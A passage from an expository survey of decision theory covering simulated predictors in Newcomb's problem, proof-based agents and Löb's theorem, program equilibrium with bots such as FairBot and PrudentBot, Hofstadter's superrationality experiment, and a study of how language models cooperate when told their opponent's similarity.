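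The argument also depends on whom the simulation cares about. The simulated participant will probably cease to exist soon after choosing and can't spend the money. If it cares only about itself, its choice affects nothing it cares about. The participant should then decide as though they were real, so CDT recommends two-boxing and EDT one-boxing, as before. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation has almost the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure that it isn't that person. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, since people care about their future selves although they change from minute to minute. If the participant is equally likely to be real or simulated, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as the simulation values the real person's money at more than a thousandth of its value to that person.

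### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't simulate a participant perfectly might run several simulations and follow the majority. Neal works through a case with three. The participant one-boxes with probability p, using some random process, and each simulation does the same independently. The chance that at least two simulations one-box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real participant's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). These are highest when p is about 0.99983, so the participant should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. A single simulation that two-boxes doesn't change the majority, whereas the real participant gains $1,000 by two-boxing. The expected winnings are $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always one-boxing.

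The participants can reach the same answer while they deliberate. With three simulations and one real person, each participant is 25% confident of being real, so one-boxing costs an average of $250. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected benefit of one-boxing is 0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000. The cost and benefit are equal when p is about 0.99983. A participant who expects the others to use this probability has no reason to choose a different one, like the driver who expects to follow his plan at the other junction.

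Neal thinks the eight-cent gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice. The gain does show that they can benefit from acting differently, but they still use the same probability and so follow the same policy.

The case also exposes a weakness in the causal argument for one-boxing. If a participant is certain that all the others will take both boxes, their own choice can't change the majority. One-boxing then loses $250 on average and gains nothing, so CDT recommends two-boxing. If every participant reasons this way, the real one leaves with $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore also stable, and CDT alone doesn't rule it out. This can't happen with a single simulation, because its choice always determines what goes in the box.

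### Why the argument does not cover every copy or predictor

Uncertainty about which copy one is doesn't by itself make a CDT agent cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Defecting still adds 1 to its own payoff, whichever player it is. Cooperating adds 2 to the other player's payoff, so the agent will cooperate only if it values that payoff at least half as much as its own. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation has no winnings of its own, so it is easier to suppose that it cares about the real person's winnings.

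Many predictors don't create anything the agent could mistake for itself. In Neal's scenarios without simulation, participants know they are real, so CDT still recommends two-boxing. The same is true if the predictor proves what a program will do without running it, even if the proof makes the prediction certain.

A predictor could simulate an AI perfectly. Neal leaves open whether an AI should decide as a person would, because it is unclear whether running the same program on two computers creates two conscious beings or one.

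## Programs that reason about their own and others' source code

A program can reason about itself, its surroundings, and other programs whose code it can read, just as a predictor can work out what a program will do from its code. Logicians and computer scientists have used this to formalize some questions about copies and predictors so that the answers can be proved. Several of these answers surprise even specialists.

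### An agent that decides by proof

Suppose an agent knows its own source code and has a program that describes its surroundings, including any copies and predictors, and calculates its payoff. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I output a, the payoff is u", then performs the act with the best proved payoff. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that goes through possible payoffs from best to worst. For each one, it checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that some act leads to that payoff. It performs the first act that passes this check.

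In Retro Blackmail, the possible payoffs in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. The agent first looks for an action that it can prove leads to 0, the highest payoff. It can't prove that paying leads to 0, because a researcher who foresaw payment would attack. It can prove that refusing does, because the researcher's forecast depends on the agent's code, so the agent refuses. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates.

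This agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because its proofs about its surroundings must establish which parts run its code, however the code is written there. So it doesn't need the graph of logical dependence that functional decision theory (FDT) takes as given. But the design is an ideal, since no computer can always determine whether a proof exists. It also works only if the agent can prove exactly how much utility each act would produce, which is rarely possible when chance affects the outcome.

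### The five-and-ten problem

Proof-based agents can go wrong even without a copy or a predictor. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. This seems safe, since it is hard to see how the agent could prove that the smaller bill is worth more.

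It can do so because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to systems such as Peano arithmetic that can express claims about their own proofs by using numbers to stand for them. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S. Even a trustworthy system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. If it proved the conditional for "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

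Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, mention the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows that believing in the cure would make it work, and who reasons like one of these systems, will come to believe in it and recover.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument runs as follows:

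1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent can find.
2. The agent then has a proof that the $5 is worth more, so it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of S is true too.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can reproduce this reasoning, because it has the agent's code.
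6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S, so the agent takes the $5.

If the agent searches only proofs up to a certain length, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and the limit must be high enough.

S is misleading, but it is true because this agent never takes the $10. The agent can also prove that taking the $10 would yield $10, which together with S implies only that it won't take the $10. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski compares the agent to a person who is sure they will take the $10 and thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. The person's absurd belief is harmless, unlike the agent's, because it is about the worse option.

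### Repairs and their limits

Soares and Fallenstein's agent solves this problem by searching from the best payoff downward. It first looks for an act that provably yields $10, and performs the first one it finds. Suppose it proved "if I take the $5, I get $10". It would then take the $5 and get only $5, so the proved statement would be false. If its proof system proves only truths, this can't happen, and the agent takes the $10.

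The repair works because the agent is evaluating itself. Suppose the agent applies the same method to a program that can output High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but always outputs Low. The statement "If the program outputs Medium, it gets 3" is provable because the program never outputs Medium, so the method may identify Medium as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that such proofs capture what would happen if the program acted differently, and wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

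Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take one bill immediately takes the other. S, together with the fact that taking the $10 yields $10, implies that the agent will take the $5. If the agent proved this, the rule would make it take the $10 instead, so a system that proves only truths can't prove S. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's essay, Garrabrant warns that the rule relies on the prover drawing every consequence of what it has proved. A prover that doesn't do this might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". The rule would then not apply, and the agent could again take the $5.

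Having the agent ignore proofs about its own act isn't enough either. Garrabrant imagines twins with the same code who each choose a bill and get nothing if their choices differ. A twin that ignores proofs about itself might still prove that the other takes the $5, and then take the $5 to match.

The agent could instead take a random bill with some tiny probability, so that it can never prove that it won't take the $10. However, an agent that explores may eventually do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. Taking the $10 by accident can also have a different result from taking it deliberately. In Garrabrant's view, a private source of true randomness effectively lets an agent follow causal decision theory (CDT). This is harmless when the agent is choosing between two bills, but an agent facing a copy would judge cooperation by what happens when it cooperates and the copy doesn't,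 as if its own hardware had malfunctioned.

### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor has the agent's code and fills the opaque box only if it finds a short proof that the agent will one-box. The agent searches through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, and it can repeat the predictor's entire search as part of its own.

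If the predictor had found a proof that the agent one-boxes, the box would be full. The agent would work this out and prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, the highest payoff on its list. It would then two-box, so the predictor would have proved something false. The predictor therefore finds no such proof and leaves the box empty. The agent works this out too, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

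A simpler agent can do better than a more powerful one. If the predictor can reproduce the simpler agent's whole calculation, that agent can prove that the predictor will forecast its choice correctly, whatever it chooses. It therefore one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. The more powerful agent does worse because it already treats the forecast as a known fact when it compares its options.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar result in a game by Vladimir Slepnev. A person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person fully. The person can't simulate the agent but knows it is a good predictor, so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the most it can get against a 9.

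In Drescher's problem, the agent would do better to decide on one-boxing before it calculates the forecast, and then ignore the result. This applies updateless choice to calculations as well as observations, and leads to the same difficulty as counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.

### Program equilibrium

Suppose two players each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

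One such pair is two copies of a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and credit J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee with presenting the idea in the 1980s. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submitted a different program, the other player's CliqueBot would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1.

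Players who follow CDT can submit CliqueBot too, so this result doesn't require evidential decision theory or FDT. They can do so because each player causally affects what the opposing program does, like the programmer who writes a program before anyone copies it. Critch (2016) remarks in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that each program benefits from its decision through a causal path that comes before the decision.

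Requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile. If one player adds a comment that doesn't change what the program does, or writes the same procedure in another language, both programs defect. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". The players could give each program a list of acceptable opponents, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belonged on it.

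### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its choice depends on what the opponent will do rather than how the opponent's code is written. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. FairBot 1 will cooperate once it proves that FairBot 2 will, which depends on what FairBot 2 can prove about FairBot 1, and so on. Critch and colleagues put a similar question to about 100 computer science students and faculty members over several talks. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof and defect. In fact they cooperate, as Slepnev first proved:

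1. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".
2. If A is provable, FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
4. The proof system can establish step 3 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
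5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Critch and colleagues explain how Löb's theorem avoids the apparent regress. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence, in this case "if this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate". Anyone who had a proof of the sentence could check it and derive that both programs cooperate. The programs would find that derivation and cooperate. So if the sentence is provable, both programs cooperate, which is what the sentence claims. This reasoning therefore proves the sentence, so both programs cooperate.

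The theorem that misleads the agent in the five-and-ten problem therefore helps here. In both cases a program acts on a proof, and its act makes the proved statement true. Whether the result is good depends on which proof triggers which act. Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with a proof of mutual defection in place of a proof of mutual cooperation.

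FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or use different proof systems, provided that the proof systems have enough in common. They also cooperate with some programs that use a different rule, such as one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". This statement resembles those a proof-based agent looks for about its own actions, but the program cooperates both with itself and with FairBot.

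### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They give the mock example of a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, which wouldn't make anyone feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

PrudentBot, their improvement, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. The payoffs to the program in each row are:

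| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't prove that DefectBot will cooperate, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. Peano arithmetic can't do this. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that even one statement has no proof would prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic alone for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

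Barasz and colleagues prove that something like the test against DefectBot is necessary. They consider programs that decide only by what they can prove about the opponent's behavior. If such a program considers only what the opponent does against it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it can distinguish them only by considering what they do against another program.

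No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that rewards or punishes a particular feature of other programs. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues think programmers are unlikely to produce TrollBot by accident, but they have no formal definition of a natural opponent that would exclude it.

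### Limits on proof length

FairBot, as described, may have to search forever, so no one could actually run it. Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, this version can't even prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so it defects against it. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate with each other whenever k is large enough. The result also covers pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates if it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate.

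According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), how large k must be is still an open problem. The search can also be slow, because a program that checks every string in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. The theorem holds for any search order, so programmers could have both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first. Critch and colleagues note that the programs would then finish in a fraction of a second.

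A bounded PrudentBot is harder to design, and Critch and colleagues listed whether one exists as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the difficulty arises because PrudentBot sometimes has to prove that another program's search will fail, and this proof may have to be longer than any the other program checks.

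Suppose a program searches for a proof, of up to k characters, that it will itself defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, so the proof system would have proved something false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of up to k characters shows that it does. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids the corresponding problem by using a stronger proof system, but a bounded version can only search for longer proofs. How much longer depends on an unsolved problem about how many characters a system needs to prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction.

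Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when a bounded FairBot meets a CUPOD with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had left open. In their proof system, swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout FairBot's code gives CUPOD. By symmetry, the two programs must choose opposite acts. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever limit they share. A computer has checked this result and the result that two bounded FairBots cooperate.

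### Cooperation by simulation

A program could run its opponent's code and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld avoided this problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move.

When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain copies that choice, so both players always cooperate. With ε at 1%, the average chain length is 100.

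Against Oesterheld's program, a defector gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. A cooperator gets 2, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most one half. With ε at 1%, a defector averages 1.02. The program doesn't need proofs, but it is slightly less safe than FairBot because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. At the same ε, it averages 0.99 against DefectBot, compared with 1 for FairBot.

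Players may not agree on a method in advance, so it matters whether these programs can cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate. If FairBot could prove that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and the simulating program would copy it. By Löb's theorem, FairBot finds this proof. PrudentBot needs a small change because the simulating program occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's modified version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with a high enough probability. CliqueBot still cooperates only with itself.

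The method is hard to extend to more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that a program with two opponents would have to simulate both, and each simulation would start an average of 2 − 2ε more. If ε is below one half, this average is greater than one, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out.

### What the theorems assume, and which equilibrium they leave open

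These results assume that each program has the other's true code, and people and institutions rarely understand each other that well. The proof-based results also assume that the proof system proves only truths and that the programs can search far enough to find the proofs they need. Barasz and colleagues call their setting artificial and say their theorems do not show that intelligent agents in general will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

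Partial knowledge of a program's code can be useless if it doesn't reveal how the program will act. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player could replace a program that cooperates with one that defects, without losing the opponent's cooperation. They prove that if players under this assumption choose their programs deterministically, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

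Even with full access to the code, players can't tell from the theorems which equilibrium to expect. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by submitting a different program against one that always defects. FairBot allows safe cooperation, but only if the other player submits a program that responds to it.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. The populations contained eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CUPOD. Every population ended in full cooperation, though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. When two more programs were added, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. This is some reason for optimism where programs compete over many rounds, but the result depends on which programs are available at the start. It also does not help two players who must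 each submit a program once, without knowing what the other will submit.

The prisoner's dilemma has an obvious best outcome for the two players together, but many games have several good outcomes that favor different players. In Slepnev's number game, the players could split the $10 evenly, or one could get $9 and the other $1. If one program accepts only an even split and the other accepts only the $9 share, both get nothing, even if each can read the other's code perfectly. Barasz and colleagues found that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but don't provide a way to resolve it. Three programs that must divide a prize by majority agreement face an even harder problem, because any two of them can agree to leave out the third.

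## Cooperation between agents that are similar but not identical

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate because each can read the other's code. People can't do that, but two people in a prisoner's dilemma may still have grounds to think they reason alike. In 1983, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter tested whether this would lead people to cooperate. He described the result in *Scientific American* and again in *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

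### Hofstadter's experiment

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends, asking each to cooperate or defect without consulting anyone. Each person's choice counted as their move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each person would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them to make as much money as possible for themselves, not to try to beat the others.

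Hofstadter hoped they would all cooperate. He argued that if reasoning settles what to do in the dilemma, all rational players will reach the same conclusion, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 get the same answer. Each player then only has to compare the $57 they get if everyone cooperates with the $19 they get if everyone defects. He called players superrational if they reason like this and count on one another to do so.

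Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each. The six cooperators got $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, wanted to cooperate but reasoned that one person's choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Another, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he expected six or seven cooperators, and he defected because that would earn him about three times as much. Among the cooperators, one tossed a coin and another didn't want to appear in a magazine as a defector. None of those Hofstadter quotes gave the superrational argument.

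Hofstadter thought his friends had missed the critical step, and wished his letter had stressed how rational everyone was. But a participant who accepted his argument would still have needed to know how many others accepted it. Suppose that of the nineteen others, k will choose as the participant does, and regardless of that choice, c will cooperate and the rest will defect. Cooperating earns 3(k + c) dollars and defecting earns 19 + 4c, so cooperating is better only if 3k is more than 19 + c. This requires k to be at least seven if c is zero, and at least nine if c is six. Nothing in the replies suggests that k was that large, so even an evidential reasoner who knew these friends well should probably have defected.

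### What weakens the link between similar agents

The argument is much simpler for exact copies in a symmetric game, where the players have the same options and trading places would swap their payoffs. Copies choose alike whether or not they are rational. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) prefers to argue from similarity partly because there is usually no one to assure the players that they are all rational. Small differences between near-copies, such as a forgotten childhood memory or the font of the letter, don't weaken the argument unless they affect someone's reasoning.

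Information about what others will do can undermine cooperation between similar agents. In Oesterheld's version of the game, each of twenty participants can either give $2 to each of the others or take $5. They get $38 each if all give and $5 each if all take. A participant who has decided to give meets a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting the answers. The postal worker says that eighteen of the other nineteen will take the money. The participant's own choice now reveals almost nothing new about the others. If the forecast is right, the participant gets $2 by giving and $7 by taking, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking. If everyone hears a similar forecast, nearly everyone takes the money, which makes the forecast true. Oesterheld favors an updateless answer, under which participants give despite the forecast.

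When players have different roles, each is tempted to claim an exception to cooperating. A participant named Dennis would do best if everyone cooperated except people named Dennis. But he favors this rule because it benefits him, and a participant named Dana has the same kind of reason to favor an exception for Dana. If Dennis defects for that reason, he should expect the others to defect too.

Players can also differ in what they care about and which arguments they accept. Acting for a particular reason is no evidence of what people who don't share that reason will do. Someone who cooperates because they accept the argument for superrationality therefore learns little about what nineteen players who reject it will do.

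Similarity can even make cooperation less likely. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people who each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. If each of the other nineteen refrains independently with probability p, refraining has an expected value of $1,000 × p¹⁹, which is more than $100 only when p is above about 0.89. Someone who wavers slightly may infer that the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". It can lead similar people to push even though none of them would gain by pushing if the rest refrained.

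### When it is unclear what counts as the same choice

An agent can expect others to make the same choice only if it knows which of their options correspond to its own. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a prisoner's dilemma between two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2. The first values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3, and the second values a dollar spent on Town 2 at 3. If both give to global warming, each values the result at 40,000, and if both give to their own towns, at 30,000. If only one gives to global warming, it values the result at 20,000 and the other fund values it at 50,000.

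The funds have different options, but matching one fund's "my town" with the other's is natural because the payoffs then have the same pattern for both. If one fund had ten times as much money, superrationality alone wouldn't determine whether making the same choice means giving the same amount to global warming, giving the same share of the budget, or giving whatever amount is an equal sacrifice for each fund by its own values.

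Even a symmetric game may not determine which of one player's options corresponds to which of the other's. In a game from the forum post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, two players each choose heads or tails, and both get 1 if they choose alike and 0 otherwise. Exact copies always get 1. In a second game, they get 1 only if they choose differently, so copies that choose deterministically always get 0. If the copies can toss coins independently, they get 1 half the time, but if their random number generators also match, they always get 0.

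Yet the second game is the same as the first, except that the names of one player's options are switched. In classical game theory, renaming options makes no difference to a game, but here it determines whether copies win or lose. The post accepts the reasoning in both games and concludes that people shouldn't expect superrationality to yield a neat general theory of games.

The prisoner's dilemma avoids this difficulty because the payoffs show which of each player's options is cooperative, whatever it is called. In the penny games, each player's two options are equally good, so the options can be matched between players only by name.

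A commenter on the post suggests letting the players see numbers, so that player 1 can choose heads and player 2 tails. The reply is that numbering the twins also removes the guarantee that they will choose alike in the prisoner's dilemma. Another commenter suggests that the copies generate random numbers by tossing coins and then exchange them. The copy with the lower number would choose one option and the copy with the higher number the other. This works if the tosses are independent, but exact copies in identical surroundings would send each other the same number.

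Hofstadter had already used chance in this way. In his Platonia Dilemma, an oil trillionaire offers each of twenty people a billion dollars if that person is the only one to reply. The best shared policy is for each to reply with probability 1/20, which gives each person about a 1.9% chance of winning. Chance lets the twenty act differently even though they all follow the same policy.

### A signal of how similar two policies are

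An outside measurement of how similar two agents are can partly substitute for their reading each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two people each submit a policy to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each policy receives a number measuring how much the two policies differ. Suppose each person chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number it receives is at or below the threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

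If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one person lowers theirs to 0.9. The gap of 0.1 makes that person's policy cooperate 80% of the time and the other's 90% of the time. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, defecting 20% of the time adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the person's expected payoff, and the other policy's defections subtract 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The person therefore gains nothing, and would lose if the payoff for mutual cooperation were higher than 2.

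As with programs that read each other's code, causal decision theory (CDT) can endorse this arrangement, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Which other outcomes are equilibria depends on how difference is measured. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that a suitable measure can support any outcome that is better for each player than the worst the other could force on them. In one such outcome, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Under some intuitive restrictions on the measure, the best equilibrium in games like the prisoner's dilemma is unique and treats both players equally. In asymmetric games, there is no obvious choice among the many ways to define similarity.

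### Similarity equilibrium

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues apply similarity to the players' reasoning about their acts. Suppose everyone in a symmetric game follows strategy s. A player who considers switching to another strategy t expects each of the others to switch to t with probability b and otherwise to stay with s. The strategy s is a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks better than staying. For two players, this means that for every t,

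u(s, s) ≥ b × u(t, t) + (1 − b) × u(t, s),

where u(t, s) is a player's payoff from playing t against s.

If b is 0, the condition becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(t, s), which defines a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. If b is 1, it becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(t, t), so s must be the best strategy if everyone follows the same one. Exact copies that reason this way therefore reach the best symmetric outcome.

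In any similarity equilibrium, each player gets within R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹) of the best symmetric payoff, where n is the number of players and R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In a small group, this gap is small when b is a little below 1. The bound holds because all the others follow a player's switch with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and when they don't, the player falls short by at most R. With two players and b at 0.9, the shortfall is at most 10% of R. With ten players it is at most 61%, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows.

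In the dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, there are two switches to check:

| What both players do now | Payoff from staying | Expected payoff from switching | Switching is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b | b is above 1/2 |
| Cooperate | 2 | b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b | b is below 1/2 |

Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/2. When b is exactly 1/2, the players are in equilibrium if they both cooperate with the same probability, whatever that probability is.

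EDT required a 0.75 probability of matching in the same game. The figures differ because b is the probability that the other player follows a switch, and a player who doesn't follow keeps making the same choice, whereas a player who doesn't match does the opposite of what the agent does. If both players are defecting, for example, the other player might follow a switch to cooperation but has no reason to cooperate if the agent keeps defecting.

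Both thresholds express the same requirement. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2, so the agent's choice must raise the probability of that cooperation by more than one half. If the other player matches the agent's choice with probability q, the probability rises from 1 − q to q, an increase of 2q − 1, which is more than one half when q is above 0.75. If the other player follows the agent's choice with probability b, the increase is b. A player who copies the agent half the time and tosses a coin otherwise has a b of 0.5 and matches the agent 75% of the time.

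When b is between 0 and 1, some games have no similarity equilibrium. One example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players choose rock, each would rather switch to paper, which scores 2 if the other player stays with rock and 1 if the other also switches. If both choose at random, each scores 1/3 on average. Each would then rather switch to rock, which still averages 1/3 if the other keeps choosing at random but scores 1 if the other also switches.

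Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of how language models decide, not as a theory of how an ideal agent should.

### Language models given similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models on this dilemma. They asked each model to maximize its own points and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They collected ten samples for each decision. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

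Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of samples, at a score of 80%, and fell to zero at a score of 100%. With ten samples, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the intermediate rates are rough.

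The models' written reasoning contains both ways of calculating the threshold. Given a score of 40%, Qwen assumed the other agent would copy it 40% of the time and otherwise defect. It calculated expected payoffs of 0.8 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and derived a threshold of 50%. At 80%, Claude compared 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, which assumes the other agent does the opposite whenever it doesn't match. At 100%, Claude sometimes argued instead that two identical reasoners would both see that defection dominates.

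The models responded to changes in the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 6, lowered the predicted threshold for cooperation to 20%. Raising them to 10 and 11 lowered it to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once similarity scores reached 10% to 30%. The prompt's wording also affected cooperation, though the theory gives no reason why it should. When the prompt reported how different the agents were, rather than how similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude never cooperated.

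The effect was weaker with more players. In a game with three players, each could contribute 1 to a pool that grew by half and was then shared equally. The predicted threshold is again a score of 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time and Claude never contributed. Of the five models tested, only Gemini contributed at high rates, and it did so at scores of 60% and above.

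Kundu and colleagues also told models that the scores came from particular tests, such as moral dilemmas or exam questions. The stated source made little difference, even when it was random die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to the models. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized the scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Part of the cooperation in the main experiment may therefore be a response to the word "similar" rather than to evidence about the other agent.

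The models played one another with similarity scores based on how often their answers to a test agreed, and their payoffs depended on which test was used. Scores from moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the models' answers agreed much less, and the average was 1.02, barely above the payoff for mutual defection. It rose to 1.62 when the models instead judged their similarity from each other's answers and explanations, because they rated themselves as far more alike than their answers were. These ratings increased cooperation, but they could also lead a model to cooperate with an agent that will defect.

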